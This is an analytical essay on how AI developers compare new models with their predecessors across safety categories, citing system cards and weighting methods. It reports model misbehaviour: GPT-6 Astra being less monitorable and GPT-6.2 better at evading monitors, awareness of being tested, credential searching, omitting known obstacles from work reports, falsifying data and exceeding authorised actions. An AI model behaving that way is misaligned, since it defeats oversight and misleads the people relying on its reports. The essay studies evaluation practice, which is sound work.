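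A model can also do worse on a single safety test item because it has become more capable. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents tasks that contain a trap, such as a software package that secretly sends login details to an outside server when installed. An agent that cannot install the package does no harm, but a more capable successor may fall into the trap because it succeeds in installing it. The benchmark therefore pairs each task with a harmless twin and scores an agent's safety only on tasks whose twin the agent completed. Two versions of a model may then be scored on different sets of tasks, so a fair comparison should cover only the tasks whose twins both versions completed.

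### How finely to divide the categories

Xu and Wu's figures for the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 show how the verdict on a single set of 500 knowledge questions changes with finer divisions:

| Division of the questions | Groups | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| One total | 1 | 0 |
| Level of difficulty | 3 | 0 |
| Academic discipline | 13 | 2 |
| Single questions | 500 | 25 |

For single questions, the table counts only reliable losses. Average scores fell in two disciplines, medicine (by 3.2 points over 57 questions) and military science (by 27.5 points over only four). If the groups in the table were hazards, the update would pass per-hazard non-regression at the first two levels and fail at the other two. The result depends on how the questions are grouped as well as on the number of groups. Sorting by difficulty spread the medical questions across groups in which other subjects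 improved, so the loss in medicine did not show in the group averages.

If the prompts and weights stay the same, merging categories can only make a "no worse" test easier to pass. The failure rate of a merged category is a weighted average of the rates of its parts, so it cannot rise unless at least one part rises. In the Gemma results, a developer could merge cybercrime and misinformation into "online harm". With equal weights, the attack success rate of the merged category would fall from 32.0% to 27.4%, hiding the regression on misinformation. This gives a developer who wants to release a model a reason to merge categories, and a critic who wants to stop the release a reason to split them.

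Single prompts are clearly too fine a unit for a release rule. If Xu and Wu's items had been safety tests, a rule applied to each prompt would have blocked all three upgrades, including the one that raised the mathematics score by 7.3 points. Each test prompt also represents many similar requests. If a new version starts giving an unsafe reply to one wording of a question but stops doing so for another, users may be no worse off.

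One way to choose an intermediate level of detail is to ask which failures people would be willing to trade for one another. The per-hazard rule allows offsetting within a category, so a category should contain only failures that people would accept trading. Two wordings of the same insult would then share a category, with weapons instructions in a separate one. Chemical and biological weapons are harder to classify because both can kill many people, but better safeguards against one do nothing for the victims of the other. The EU Code of Practice puts them in the same risk category, but its condition that no relevant benchmark score may rise means that models are compared on each relevant benchmark separately.

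This test creates a problem for defenders of per-hazard non-regression. They can claim that their rule needs no weights, but whoever draws the categories still decides which harms may offset each other. Two people who draw the categories differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same update. Still, agreeing on categories requires less than agreeing on a full set of weights.

Sometimes the important division is between users, and a single "health advice" category could hide a loss for those in one country. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) compares the safety of ChatGPT's replies by model version in 14,420 real health conversations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. GPT-5.2 broke with the trend of earlier versions in India and Nigeria but not in Brazil or Pakistan. This is weak evidence that the countries differ, because each had only 30 to 282 GPT-5.2 conversations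 and newer models also served later conversations.

Separate results for each type of weakness also help developers find out what went wrong. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, the share of programs that worked but were insecure was 17.5 points lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-4o. Over the same period, flagship models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all got worse on one type of weakness, in which an attacker's input can use up a computer's resources. When the researchers read the programs, they found the same cause in all three families. Earlier models had searched for the user's text literally, while the newest ones treated it as a search pattern, which an attacker can design to take a very long time to process. A developer who knew only that security had improved overall would have had no reason to look for this fault. The researchers recommend comparing each new version with its predecessor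 separately for each type of weakness.

A developer could apply the release rule to a modest number of categories and publish finer results within each one, so that outsiders can see what each category contains. It could also divide severe hazards more finely than mild ones, since a hidden rise in help with biological weapons would matter much more than a hidden rise in one kind of rude reply. The number of categories is limited in practice because each extra one leaves fewer prompts per category and adds another chance of a false alarm.

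Gautam and colleagues warn that a set of scenarios can be so narrow that it gives precise evidence about only part of the problem, or so broad that differences between categories are hard to interpret. They expect developers to revise their scenarios as they learn. When comparing a new version with the previous model, the developer should make those revisions before seeing the new version's results.

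## What developers have reported when a new model got worse in one category

When OpenAI and Google release a model, they publish a system card (Google calls it a model card) that reports the results of many safety tests separately, so outsiders can see some of the declines that an average would hide. In several cards from 2025 and 2026, a new version did worse than its predecessor on at least one test, and the developer nearly always released it anyway.

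### OpenAI's GPT-5 models

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT, mainly to improve its replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published more than three weeks later, compares the update with the August version in 13 categories of text conversation. It reports the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's content policies. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models handled badly, so unsafe replies are far more common in the test than in ordinary use.

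OpenAI's update raised the rate of safe replies in 12 of 13 categories. The rate rose from 78.5% to 91.0% for exploitative sexual content and from 27.3% to 92.6% for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, but fell from 93.3% to 92.5% for extremism. With all categories weighted equally, the average rose by 13 points. Extremism would have to count about 215 times as much as each other category to cancel that gain. The update also did slightly worse in two of six image categories, and its rate of made-up answers on a factual quiz rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI did not comment on any of these worse results. Its main claim was that the update had reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%.

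The extremism loss may not have been real. About two weeks later, OpenAI published results for the same two versions on a revised set of hard conversations. On this set, safe replies about extremism rose from 92.2% to 97.8%, and no text category got worse. A per-hazard non-regression rule would therefore have blocked the update based on the first results and allowed it based on the second.

The second set appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which accompanied the release of GPT-5.1 in November. The Thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers, had these shares of safe replies:

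| Category | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 46.6% | 68.4% | +21.8 |
| Personal data | 96.6% | 100.0% | +3.4 |
| Extremism | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| Self-harm, intent | 95.9% | 95.8% | −0.1 |
| Illicit, non-violent | 86.5% | 86.0% | −0.5 |
| Sexual content | 90.6% | 89.5% | −1.1 |
| Violence | 94.6% | 93.0% | −1.6 |
| Illicit, violent | 95.4% | 93.4% | −2.0 |
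| Emotional reliance | 81.2% | 78.5% | −2.7 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 97.9% | 95.0% | −2.9 |
| Hate | 88.3% | 83.9% | −4.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 95.3% | 90.1% | −5.2 |
| Harassment | 81.5% | 74.7% | −6.8 |
| Unweighted mean | 88.5% | 88.3% | −0.2 |

OpenAI described the model's safety as "comparable" to its predecessor's. It acknowledged "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content, said it was working on improvements, and released the model.

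The average is "comparable" only because of the large gain on mental health. Ten of the 13 categories got worse, and the average without mental health falls by 2 points. The result under global equivalence also depends on a very small difference in weights. The total gets slightly worse if all categories count equally, but not if mental health counts 1.1 times as much as each of the others.

OpenAI's list of regressions leaves out some that look at least as serious. Unsafe replies to requests for self-harm instructions rose from 2.1% to 5.0%. Unsafe replies also doubled for sexual content involving minors, which OpenAI may have meant to include in "disallowed sexual content", but the wording does not make this clear. The table has no margins of error, so some of the smaller regressions could be due to chance.

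OpenAI also tested the models on small groups of real users before the full launch. In these live tests, GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot), with high statistical confidence, although it had done worse on the hard test conversations. Both results could be right. The test conversations are typically very long and begin with bad behaviour from earlier models, so they measure how a model performs near the worst case, while the live tests measure how often it fails in ordinary use. Someone who judges a model by total expected harm should give more weight to the live results, but OpenAI warns that such failures are so rare that small trials measure them poorly.

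Whether GPT-5.1 Instant, the faster version, got worse depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant in all 13 categories, but worse than the October version in five, including mental health and emotional reliance. A developer could truthfully report either comparison, but GPT-5.1 replaced the October version.

Later GPT-5 models also had mixed results. In *GPT 5.5*, a post on his blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 with those for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was about equal on disallowed content and slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, the score fell from 99.8% to 96.3%, which means the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

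On a sample resembling ordinary traffic, GPT-5.5 invented tool results much less often than the previous model and was less likely to pass off partial answers as complete, but it claimed to be human and gave overconfident answers more often. OpenAI suggested that the grader might have wrongly flagged the new model more often than the old one, and planned to investigate. Mowshowitz replied that a developer who hasn't yet investigated a flaw in its own test has to assume the worst. This seems right if the developer uses the test to claim that the new model is no worse, since the burden of proof is then on the developer.

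### Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares the model with Gemini 2.0 Flash, first for a preview version from April 2025 and then for the version that Google had made generally available by June. The figures are changes in percentage points:

| Automated test | April preview | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | +4.1 | +8.7 |
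| Multilingual safety | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Image-to-text safety | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Following instructions safely | +30.1 | +33.5 |

A rise means more violations of Google's content policies in the three safety rows and an improvement in the last two rows. The preview was worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, and the general release was worse on all three.

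Google explained that it had trained the model to follow instructions more closely and to refuse requests without good reason less often. Its staff also reviewed the replies that the automated tests had flagged and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. The non-egregious losses came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction.

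If most of the flagged replies were false positives, the model may not have become less safe, but if most were real, mild violations, it did, and Google judged the harm to be small. Google did not publish how many replies fell into each group. Evaluators outside the development team also ran tests, using prompts they kept from the developers, and found content safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is a good reason to doubt that the losses were as large as the automated tests showed, although these evaluators also worked under Google's process.

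The published figures are also hard to use for either rule, because Google gave the changes but not the rates. A rise of 8.7 points would be almost a tenfold increase from a rate of 1%, but an increase of only about a fifth from 40%. Each row also combines six kinds of harm, from child sexual exploitation to unsound medical advice, so an outsider cannot tell which got worse. The card's paragraph on known safety limitations covers only the model's tone, which could seem "preachy", even though tone had improved.

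For catastrophic risks, Google instead compared the Flash model with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels. Google reasoned that Flash, being less capable, was unlikely to reach them either. This argument works only if Flash is less capable in each dangerous field, not just on average.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports much smaller changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. Policy violations rose by 0.10 points on text and 0.11 on multilingual prompts, and fell by 0.33 on images. Tone improved by 0.02 points. The card's summary says the new model "outperforms" the old one "across both safety and tone", while keeping unjustified refusals low.

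The card does not explain whether a plus sign in the safety rows is good or bad. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash card it meant more violations, and the new card supports the same reading because it labels the two positive results "non-egregious", which would make no sense for an improvement. On that reading, the model got slightly worse on two of the three safety tests while the total improved by 0.12 points, so "outperforms" is true of the total but not of every row. If the signs had the opposite meaning, the image result and the total would both be worse, so the model cannot have improved on every row under either reading.

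The losses are tiny, at about one reply in a thousand, and no sensible developer would hold back a model because of them. But a reader who saw only "across both safety and tone" in the summary sentence would probably think that nothing had got worse. Google DeepMind also explained these losses in almost the same words that Google had used for rises of up to 12.9 points, so the explanation doesn't tell an outsider how large a loss would have stopped a release.

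The company applies a firmer rule to one hazard, child safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the "required launch thresholds" for it, which are minimum standards that specialist teams had set.

### GPT-6 Astra and the loss of monitorability

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the clearest case of a developer defending a loss by pointing to gains elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. On hard conversations about disallowed content, OpenAI found Astra "on par with or better than" Sol across all evaluations, the form of claim that per-hazard non-regression requires. On images, Astra did worse on hateful content, but OpenAI noted the difference was not statistically significant.

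Astra also behaved better than Sol on many tests of how it acts when it carries out tasks with software:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Attacks with hidden instructions that succeeded within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

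Flags in the coding simulation became less common overall, but those for searching for login credentials became more common.

The more important loss was in monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the release, alongside safer replies and better behaviour. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, but those that also saw its reasoning generally did worse.

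OpenAI released Astra because its tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. It also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. This is in effect offsetting, although monitorability is not a kind of harm and instead affects how much undetected harm a model can do in every other category.

If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor, the amount of undetected misbehaviour rises only if the share that the monitor misses more than doubles. By this reasoning, a large improvement in behaviour can justify some loss of monitorability.

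OpenAI may have measured the improvement with the same kind of monitor, since it judged misbehaviour in the coding simulation by examining the models' reasoning. If a monitor had caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the flags would have fallen from 73 to 34 with no change in behaviour. Nothing suggests that the detection rate fell that much, and other evidence does not depend on reading the reasoning. For example, harmful outcomes in the simulated office work fell by more than four-fifths. OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better therefore has good support, but the fall in flags is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

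Tests can also mislead when a model recognises them. In the coding simulation, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed the cases in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

OpenAI also wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations unlike its training. The statement gives no figure for the limit, and OpenAI said only that it would share more about its approach in the following months. Without a figure, outsiders cannot tell when a model has crossed the limit, so it does little to restrain the developer.

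### Releases after GPT-6 Astra

Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, that it holds back models such as this one "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

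That explanation refers to a standard, not to the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been safer than GPT-6 Astra in every category and still have missed the standard, or it could have been worse in several. It is unclear from OpenAI's statement which is true. OpenAI therefore seems to have applied a floor. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay, but it is not evidence that OpenAI refuses to release models that have got worse in one category.

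OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17 and covers new versions of Astra and Sol. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Both had also become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI responded by adjusting the point at which the models refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz says partly made up for the loss.

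This response is close to what defenders of per-hazard non-regression want, because OpenAI addressed the regression where it occurred instead of pointing to gains elsewhere. It may cause more needless refusals, for example of requests from biologists. OpenAI apparently did not fix the other regression, on omitted obstacles, before release.

In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors, two months after OpenAI promised a limit on further losses. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI stayed within that limit or relied on the exception.

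Mowshowitz objects even to the results that stayed the same. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and he argues that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them, so an unchanged score means that safety is getting worse. The argument is plausible for tests of how a model chooses to behave, because a model could pass them by behaving well only when it suspects a test. It is weaker for tests in which a grader judges whether a reply is harmful in itself, such as one with working instructions for a weapon.

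Anthropic's latest models in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos has looser restrictions, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Two products can therefore have the same capability results but different risks, so a comparison with a predecessor has to specify which safeguards were in place.

Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a comparison from Anthropic's biology tests. Teams of experts worked on difficult problems with a model's help, and graders estimated how long the same work would have taken without it. The estimate was 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The new model is therefore considerably more useful for biological research, potentially including dangerous research. Anthropic decided that the model was still below the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical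 weapons.

A rule against any rise in dangerous capability would have counted this as a regression, but it is acceptable under a floor. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. He disagreed with Anthropic's decision on automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was making the company's research about 1.9 times as fast. Informed outsiders can therefore disagree with the developer even when both apply the same floor.

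### Which rule the decisions fit

Four of the releases have enough published numbers to apply both rules with no margin for error and with equal weights:

| Release | Per-hazard non-regression | Global equivalence | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | Fails | Passes | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Fails | Narrowly fails | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fails | Fails | 12.9 |
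| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fails | Passes | 0.11 |

The OpenAI rows count only the text categories in the card that accompanied each model, and the Google rows count the three safety tests. All four models were released, so neither developer can have applied a strict version of per-hazard non-regression to these results. With a one-point margin, the rule would have allowed the first and last releases but not the other two.

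Global equivalence does not explain the decisions either. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on all three safety tests, so no weighting of those tests could make its total better. Google's explanation makes sense only if Google gave mild violations very little weight or also counted the improvement in following instructions. The second would mean weighing safety against usefulness, which cannot support a "no worse" claim about safety.

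Perhaps developers accept worse results in mild categories but not in severe ones. Google's emphasis on "non-egregious" violations and its separate thresholds for child safety fit this idea. The results for GPT-5.1 Thinking do not fit it well, because the second-largest decline was on sexual content involving minors, which almost everyone would consider one of the most severe categories. OpenAI may have judged the remaining risk acceptable because of other safeguards in the product, or thought that failures on such hard prompts did not reliably predict failures in real use.

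In the cards for these four releases, neither company states in advance how large a loss in one category would stop a release, or which gains could make up for it. Most of the rules they do announce beforehand are minimum standards, including the child-safety thresholds and the capability thresholds in their frontier frameworks. Likewise, in its November post, OpenAI asks at each stage whether a model's combined protections are "sufficient" for its capabilities and access. The company also now requires safety cases, which need not be comparative.

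These releases may therefore not follow a comparative rule. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it includes earlier models' scores to "shed light on relative performance", and does not describe them as a condition of release. A developer that bases release on minimum standards can still write "comparable to its predecessor" in the summary, and readers may wrongly take that comparison as the reason for the release.

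### Gaps in the published record

The developers chose nearly all of these tests, along with the graders, the categories and the wording of the summaries. Outside testing helps but has limits. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36% for Sol. But Apollo had three days in total, and Astra showed awareness of being tested in up to half of the samples, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. Mowshowitz proposes that every developer run all the tests that any developer runs. This would make it harder to leave out an unfavourable category, but sharing tests more widely would also make their questions more likely to leak into training data.

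Changes in the tests make it hard to compare one card with the next. Google warns in both of its cards that it keeps revising its tests, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI also cautions that its scores for an older model may come from a later version than the one it first released. It did follow good practice when it revised some of its alignment tests in September 2026 and ran Astra on the new versions too, and when it publicly corrected an error in Astra's health results.

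The cases described here are also a small sample of a fast-growing record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, covers updates to both models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, covers GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to Luna on October 29. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has ten entries for Gemini models dated between July and early November 2026, including one for its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon.

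A larger gap is the lack of public information about rejected models. Suppose a developer trains ten candidate versions, rejects eight because a category got worse, and releases two, one of which does slightly worse on harassment. Outsiders see that the developer accepted a regression in one of its two releases, and they would see the same two cards if it had trained only those two versions. The public learned from press reports that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a developer that quietly retrains a model after a bad result normally leaves no public record. Developers could close much of this gap by stating in each card how many candidate versions they rejected and which categories had got worse in those versions.

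## How the weights between hazards are chosen

A small change in one weight can determine whether a model's total risk appears to rise or fall, as the results for GPT-5.1 Thinking showed. A developer that judges a model by its total risk therefore has to decide how much each hazard counts.

### Weights that nobody chose

Every overall score contains weights, even if its makers never discussed them. A plain average over test prompts, for example, weights each category by its number of prompts. A reviewer who reads a list of results and decides that the new version is better "on balance" is also using weights, though nobody else can see them.

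Giving each category the same number of prompts is still a choice of weights. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to combine many statistics into one score, for example to rank countries. It treats equal weighting as one way of choosing weights, and warns that a topic with more indicators than the others ends up with more weight.

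How hazards are grouped into policies also affects their weights. Contreras tested ten policies with 25 prompts each. One covers illegal activities, including drug manufacture, weapons, hacking, terrorism and financial crime, while another covers only copyright and other intellectual property. In a plain average, each policy makes up 10% of the score, so those five crimes together count as much as intellectual property. If each of the five had its own policy and 25 prompts, they would make up 5/14 of the score, or 36%.

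Some analysts give more weight to the statistics they trust most. The OECD warns that this favours whatever is easy to measure. For AI models, it would give harassment more weight than help with weapons, because testers can see at once that a message is abusive but can only estimate whether a reply would help somebody build a weapon.

### Ways of choosing weights

The table below applies several methods to the invented example, in which the failure rate rises for help with weapons and falls for the other three hazards. Each hazard's weight multiplies its failure rate per 1,000 test prompts, and harassment has a weight of 1.

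| Method | Self-harm | Privacy | Weapons | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | −34% |
| Share of real traffic | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.002 | −45% |
| Severity, levels used as weights | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −28% |
| Severity, each level ten times worse | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | +59% |
| Tenfold severity multiplied by traffic | 40 | 0.2 | 2 | −33% |
| Estimated number of people harmed | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | −35% |

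Equal weights are easy to explain, and a developer can manipulate them only by changing the hazard categories. They make sense when nobody knows which hazard is worse. But the OECD notes that they can disguise a lack of knowledge or agreement, and in the example they give weapons instructions the same weight as an insult.

Weighting by real traffic makes the total reflect the number of unsafe replies users receive, regardless of how the testers divided up their prompts, but it ignores severity. The new version could help with all 1,000 weapons requests a month and still pass, because it gives 12,500 fewer unsafe replies in the other categories. Outsiders also rarely have the traffic figures.

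A severity scale accounts for how bad each kind of failure is, which traffic doesn't measure. Suppose reviewers put harassment and privacy failures at level 2 out of 5, self-harm advice at level 4 and weapons help at level 5. These levels rank the hazards but don't show how much worse one is than another. The new version passes if the developer uses the levels themselves as weights, but fails if each level counts ten times as much as the one below. In either case the developer could truthfully say that it had used the reviewers' ratings, so it needs to state the ratio between levels before it has the results.

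Weighting by severity alone is also incomplete, because it leaves out how often people make each kind of request. When the developer multiplies the tenfold scale by that frequency, the new version passes again.

A developer can also ask experts for the weights. In the budget allocation method, each expert divides 100 points among the categories, and the developer averages the answers. The OECD considers this transparent and quick, but suitable for at most 10 to 12 categories, since people struggle to divide points consistently among more. Experts may also give points to problems they feel others have neglected instead of those that matter most. The OECD recommends a varied panel whose members know the whole field, not just one indicator. A panel of only biosecurity researchers might well give too much weight to help with weapons.

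In another method, the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare the categories two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (nine times as important). With 12 categories this takes 66 comparisons, but they overlap enough to show how consistent each expert is. The scale suits catastrophic hazards badly, because an expert who thinks weapons help is 1,000 times as bad as harassment cannot express that. Even if weapons help were rated 9 against every other category, the new version in the example would only narrowly fail, with a total of 109 against the predecessor's 108.

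One reason to ask the public is that experts have no special authority on whether a leaked medical record is worse than a minor injury. Opinion polls are cheap, but they usually measure how concerned people are about each issue, not how much of one harm they would accept to avoid another. Conjoint analysis comes closer to measuring that trade-off. Researchers ask people to choose between complete scenarios, such as two models with different failure rates, and work out the weights from their choices. According to the OECD, this needs a large sample, and the answers depend on how the researchers frame the questions. Respondents would also have to weigh risks as small as one in ten million a year, which most people find difficult.

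Finally, a developer can convert harms into a common unit. Health researchers use health-adjusted life years, in which a year at 80% of full health counts as 0.8. Suppose that each person harmed by self-harm advice loses two healthy years on average, each person harmed by harassment loses 0.05, and each victim of an attack loses 40. The new version then saves 40.5 healthy years a month in the first two categories but causes the loss of 16 through attacks. This unit gives the privacy gain no weight unless a leak damages somebody's health.

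Money can also measure privacy harms. Economists infer the value of safety from what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they value preventing one expected death at $10 million. Rich people can pay more than poor people, so a fair comparison has to use the same value for everybody. Payments to avoid small personal risks are also a doubtful guide to what a society would pay to prevent an attack on a whole city. Both conversions therefore seem more useful for frequent harms than for catastrophic ones.

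### Scales, ranges and swing weighting

A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of the measure it multiplies. If a developer reports weapons failures per 100 prompts instead of per 1,000, the number is ten times smaller, so the weight must be ten times larger to keep the total the same. In an OECD example, a country's combined score for temperature and humidity rises from one year to the next if the temperatures are in Celsius, but falls if they are in Fahrenheit.

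For the same reason, asking people how "important" weapons help is won't produce a usable weight. In a weighted sum, a weight is a rate of exchange between one more failure here and one fewer there. Swing weighting gets at this by asking how much a full move from worst to best is worth in each category:

1. Set a worst and a best plausible result for each category.
2. Imagine a model with the worst result everywhere, and choose the one category that you would most want to move to its best result. Give that move 100 points.
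3. Give each of the other moves a number of points relative to the first.
4. Divide each category's points by the length of its range to get the weight for one failure per 1,000 prompts.

One person's answers for the invented example might be:

| Hazard category | Range (failures per 1,000) | Points for the full move | Weight per failure per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 100 to 0 | 20 | 0.2 |
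| Self-harm advice | 50 to 0 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Privacy | 50 to 0 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Help with weapons | 10 to 0 | 100 | 10 |

With these weights the total rises from 84 to 102, and the new version fails. Suppose instead that the range for weapons had been 50 to 0 and the person had still given it 100 points. The weight would be 2 instead of 10, the total would fall from 68 to 54, and the new version would pass. A consistent person would have given the longer range 500 points, but people often adjust their answers too little when the range changes. If a developer publishes only the points, readers cannot calculate the weights, because they also need the ranges.

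The developer can check a person's answers by asking whether they agree with what the resulting weights imply, for example that one more weapons failure per 1,000 is as bad as 50 more harassment failures per 1,000. If the person finds that exchange absurd, at least one of their answers was wrong.

### The break-even weight

A developer may not need an exact weight at all. Give harassment, self-harm advice and privacy a weight of 1 and help with weapons a weight of w:

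- Predecessor: 40 + 30 + 20 + 2w = 90 + 2w
- New version: 20 + 20 + 15 + 6w = 55 + 6w

The totals are equal when 4w = 35, so the new version fails global equivalence once w exceeds 8.75.

Developers should publish this break-even weight whenever a category gets worse. A reviewer then only has to decide whether the true weight is above or below 8.75. Two reviewers who would choose weights of 20 and 2,000 would both reject the new version. The break-even weight also shows how much the decision depends on the choice of weights. For OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, the break-even weight on extremism was about 215, so few reviewers would dispute that the total improved. For the change from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4, the break-even weight on misinformation was only about 2.4, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

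A break-even weight needs a stated unit because its value depends on how failures are measured. The figure of 8.75 compares failure rates on test prompts. In real use, the new version gives 12,500 fewer unsafe replies a month in three categories and four more about weapons, so it does more total harm only if one weapons reply is more than 3,125 times as bad as one of the others. A reviewer who thinks a weapons reply is 1,000 times as bad would reject the new version using the 8.75 threshold but accept it using the 3,125 threshold. The figure for real use is the better guide to harm if the traffic data are reliable, and a developer could publish both.

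The calculation also assumes that the other three hazards count equally. If harassment, self-harm and privacy have weights a, b and c, the break-even weight for weapons is 5a + 2.5b + 1.25c. The break-even weight rises to 31.25 if self-harm has a weight of 10 and the other two each have a weight of 1. Reviewers can enter their own weights if the developer publishes this formula. If several categories get worse, as ten did for GPT-5.1 Thinking, no single break-even weight is enough, and reviewers need to see every change.

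### Other ways of combining categories

A developer can also limit offsetting by combining the category scores with something other than a sum, such as a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A geometric mean rewards improvement in the weakest area most. The OECD compares one country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with another that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the low scores by one point increases the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while a one-point gain on any indicator increases the second country's by only 4%.

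For the invented example, the result depends on whether the developer averages failures or safe replies. The last column shows the weight on weapons that would reverse the result, with a weight of 1 on everything else (in a geometric mean, weights are exponents):

| Overall score | Predecessor | New version | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of failure rates | 23 | 15.25 | 8.75 |
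| Geometric mean of failure rates | 14.8 | 13.8 | 1.26 |
| Geometric mean of safe-reply rates | 97.69% | 98.47% | 8.96 |
| Highest failure rate | 40 | 20 | 6.67 |

The geometric mean of failure rates responds to ratios, so a tripling counts heavily even when it starts from a very low rate. With equal weights, it would let weapons failures rise to only 8 per 1,000, compared with 37 under the arithmetic mean. Its serious flaw is that a model with no failures in one category gets a perfect score however badly it does in the others, because the product is zero.

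Taking the geometric mean of the safe-reply rates avoids that flaw but offers almost no protection against offsetting here, because the geometric and arithmetic means are nearly the same when every category is at least 96% safe.

A zero has the opposite effect when higher scores are better. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) combined four measures for twelve models: how often jailbreak attempts succeeded, how often replies neither clearly refused nor clearly complied, how much the jailbreak wording raised the success rate, and how far results on cybercrime prompts differed from those on weapons-related prompts. Each measure ran from 0 for the worst of the twelve models to 100 for the best, and the overall score was the geometric mean, so a single zero makes the overall score zero. A model that came last on one measure and first on the other three would score the same as Qwen2.5-0.5B,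 which came last on at least three. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100 although 9.4% of jailbreak attempts against it succeeded, because 100 only means the best of these twelve.

The score also counts attack success twice. Across the models, the success rate of jailbreaks and the rise caused by the jailbreak wording were correlated at 0.996, so together they gave attack success about half the weight instead of a quarter. Pal acknowledges both problems and offers the score only as a description of each model's profile.

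Part of the overlap in this case arises because the developer of the score calculated the rise from the success rate. Correlation alone would not prove double counting. The OECD discusses the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. The two have a correlation of 0.88, and the OECD leaves open whether they measure different things. Help with chemical weapons and help with biological weapons might likewise rise and fall together from model to model, but each would be a separate danger to people.

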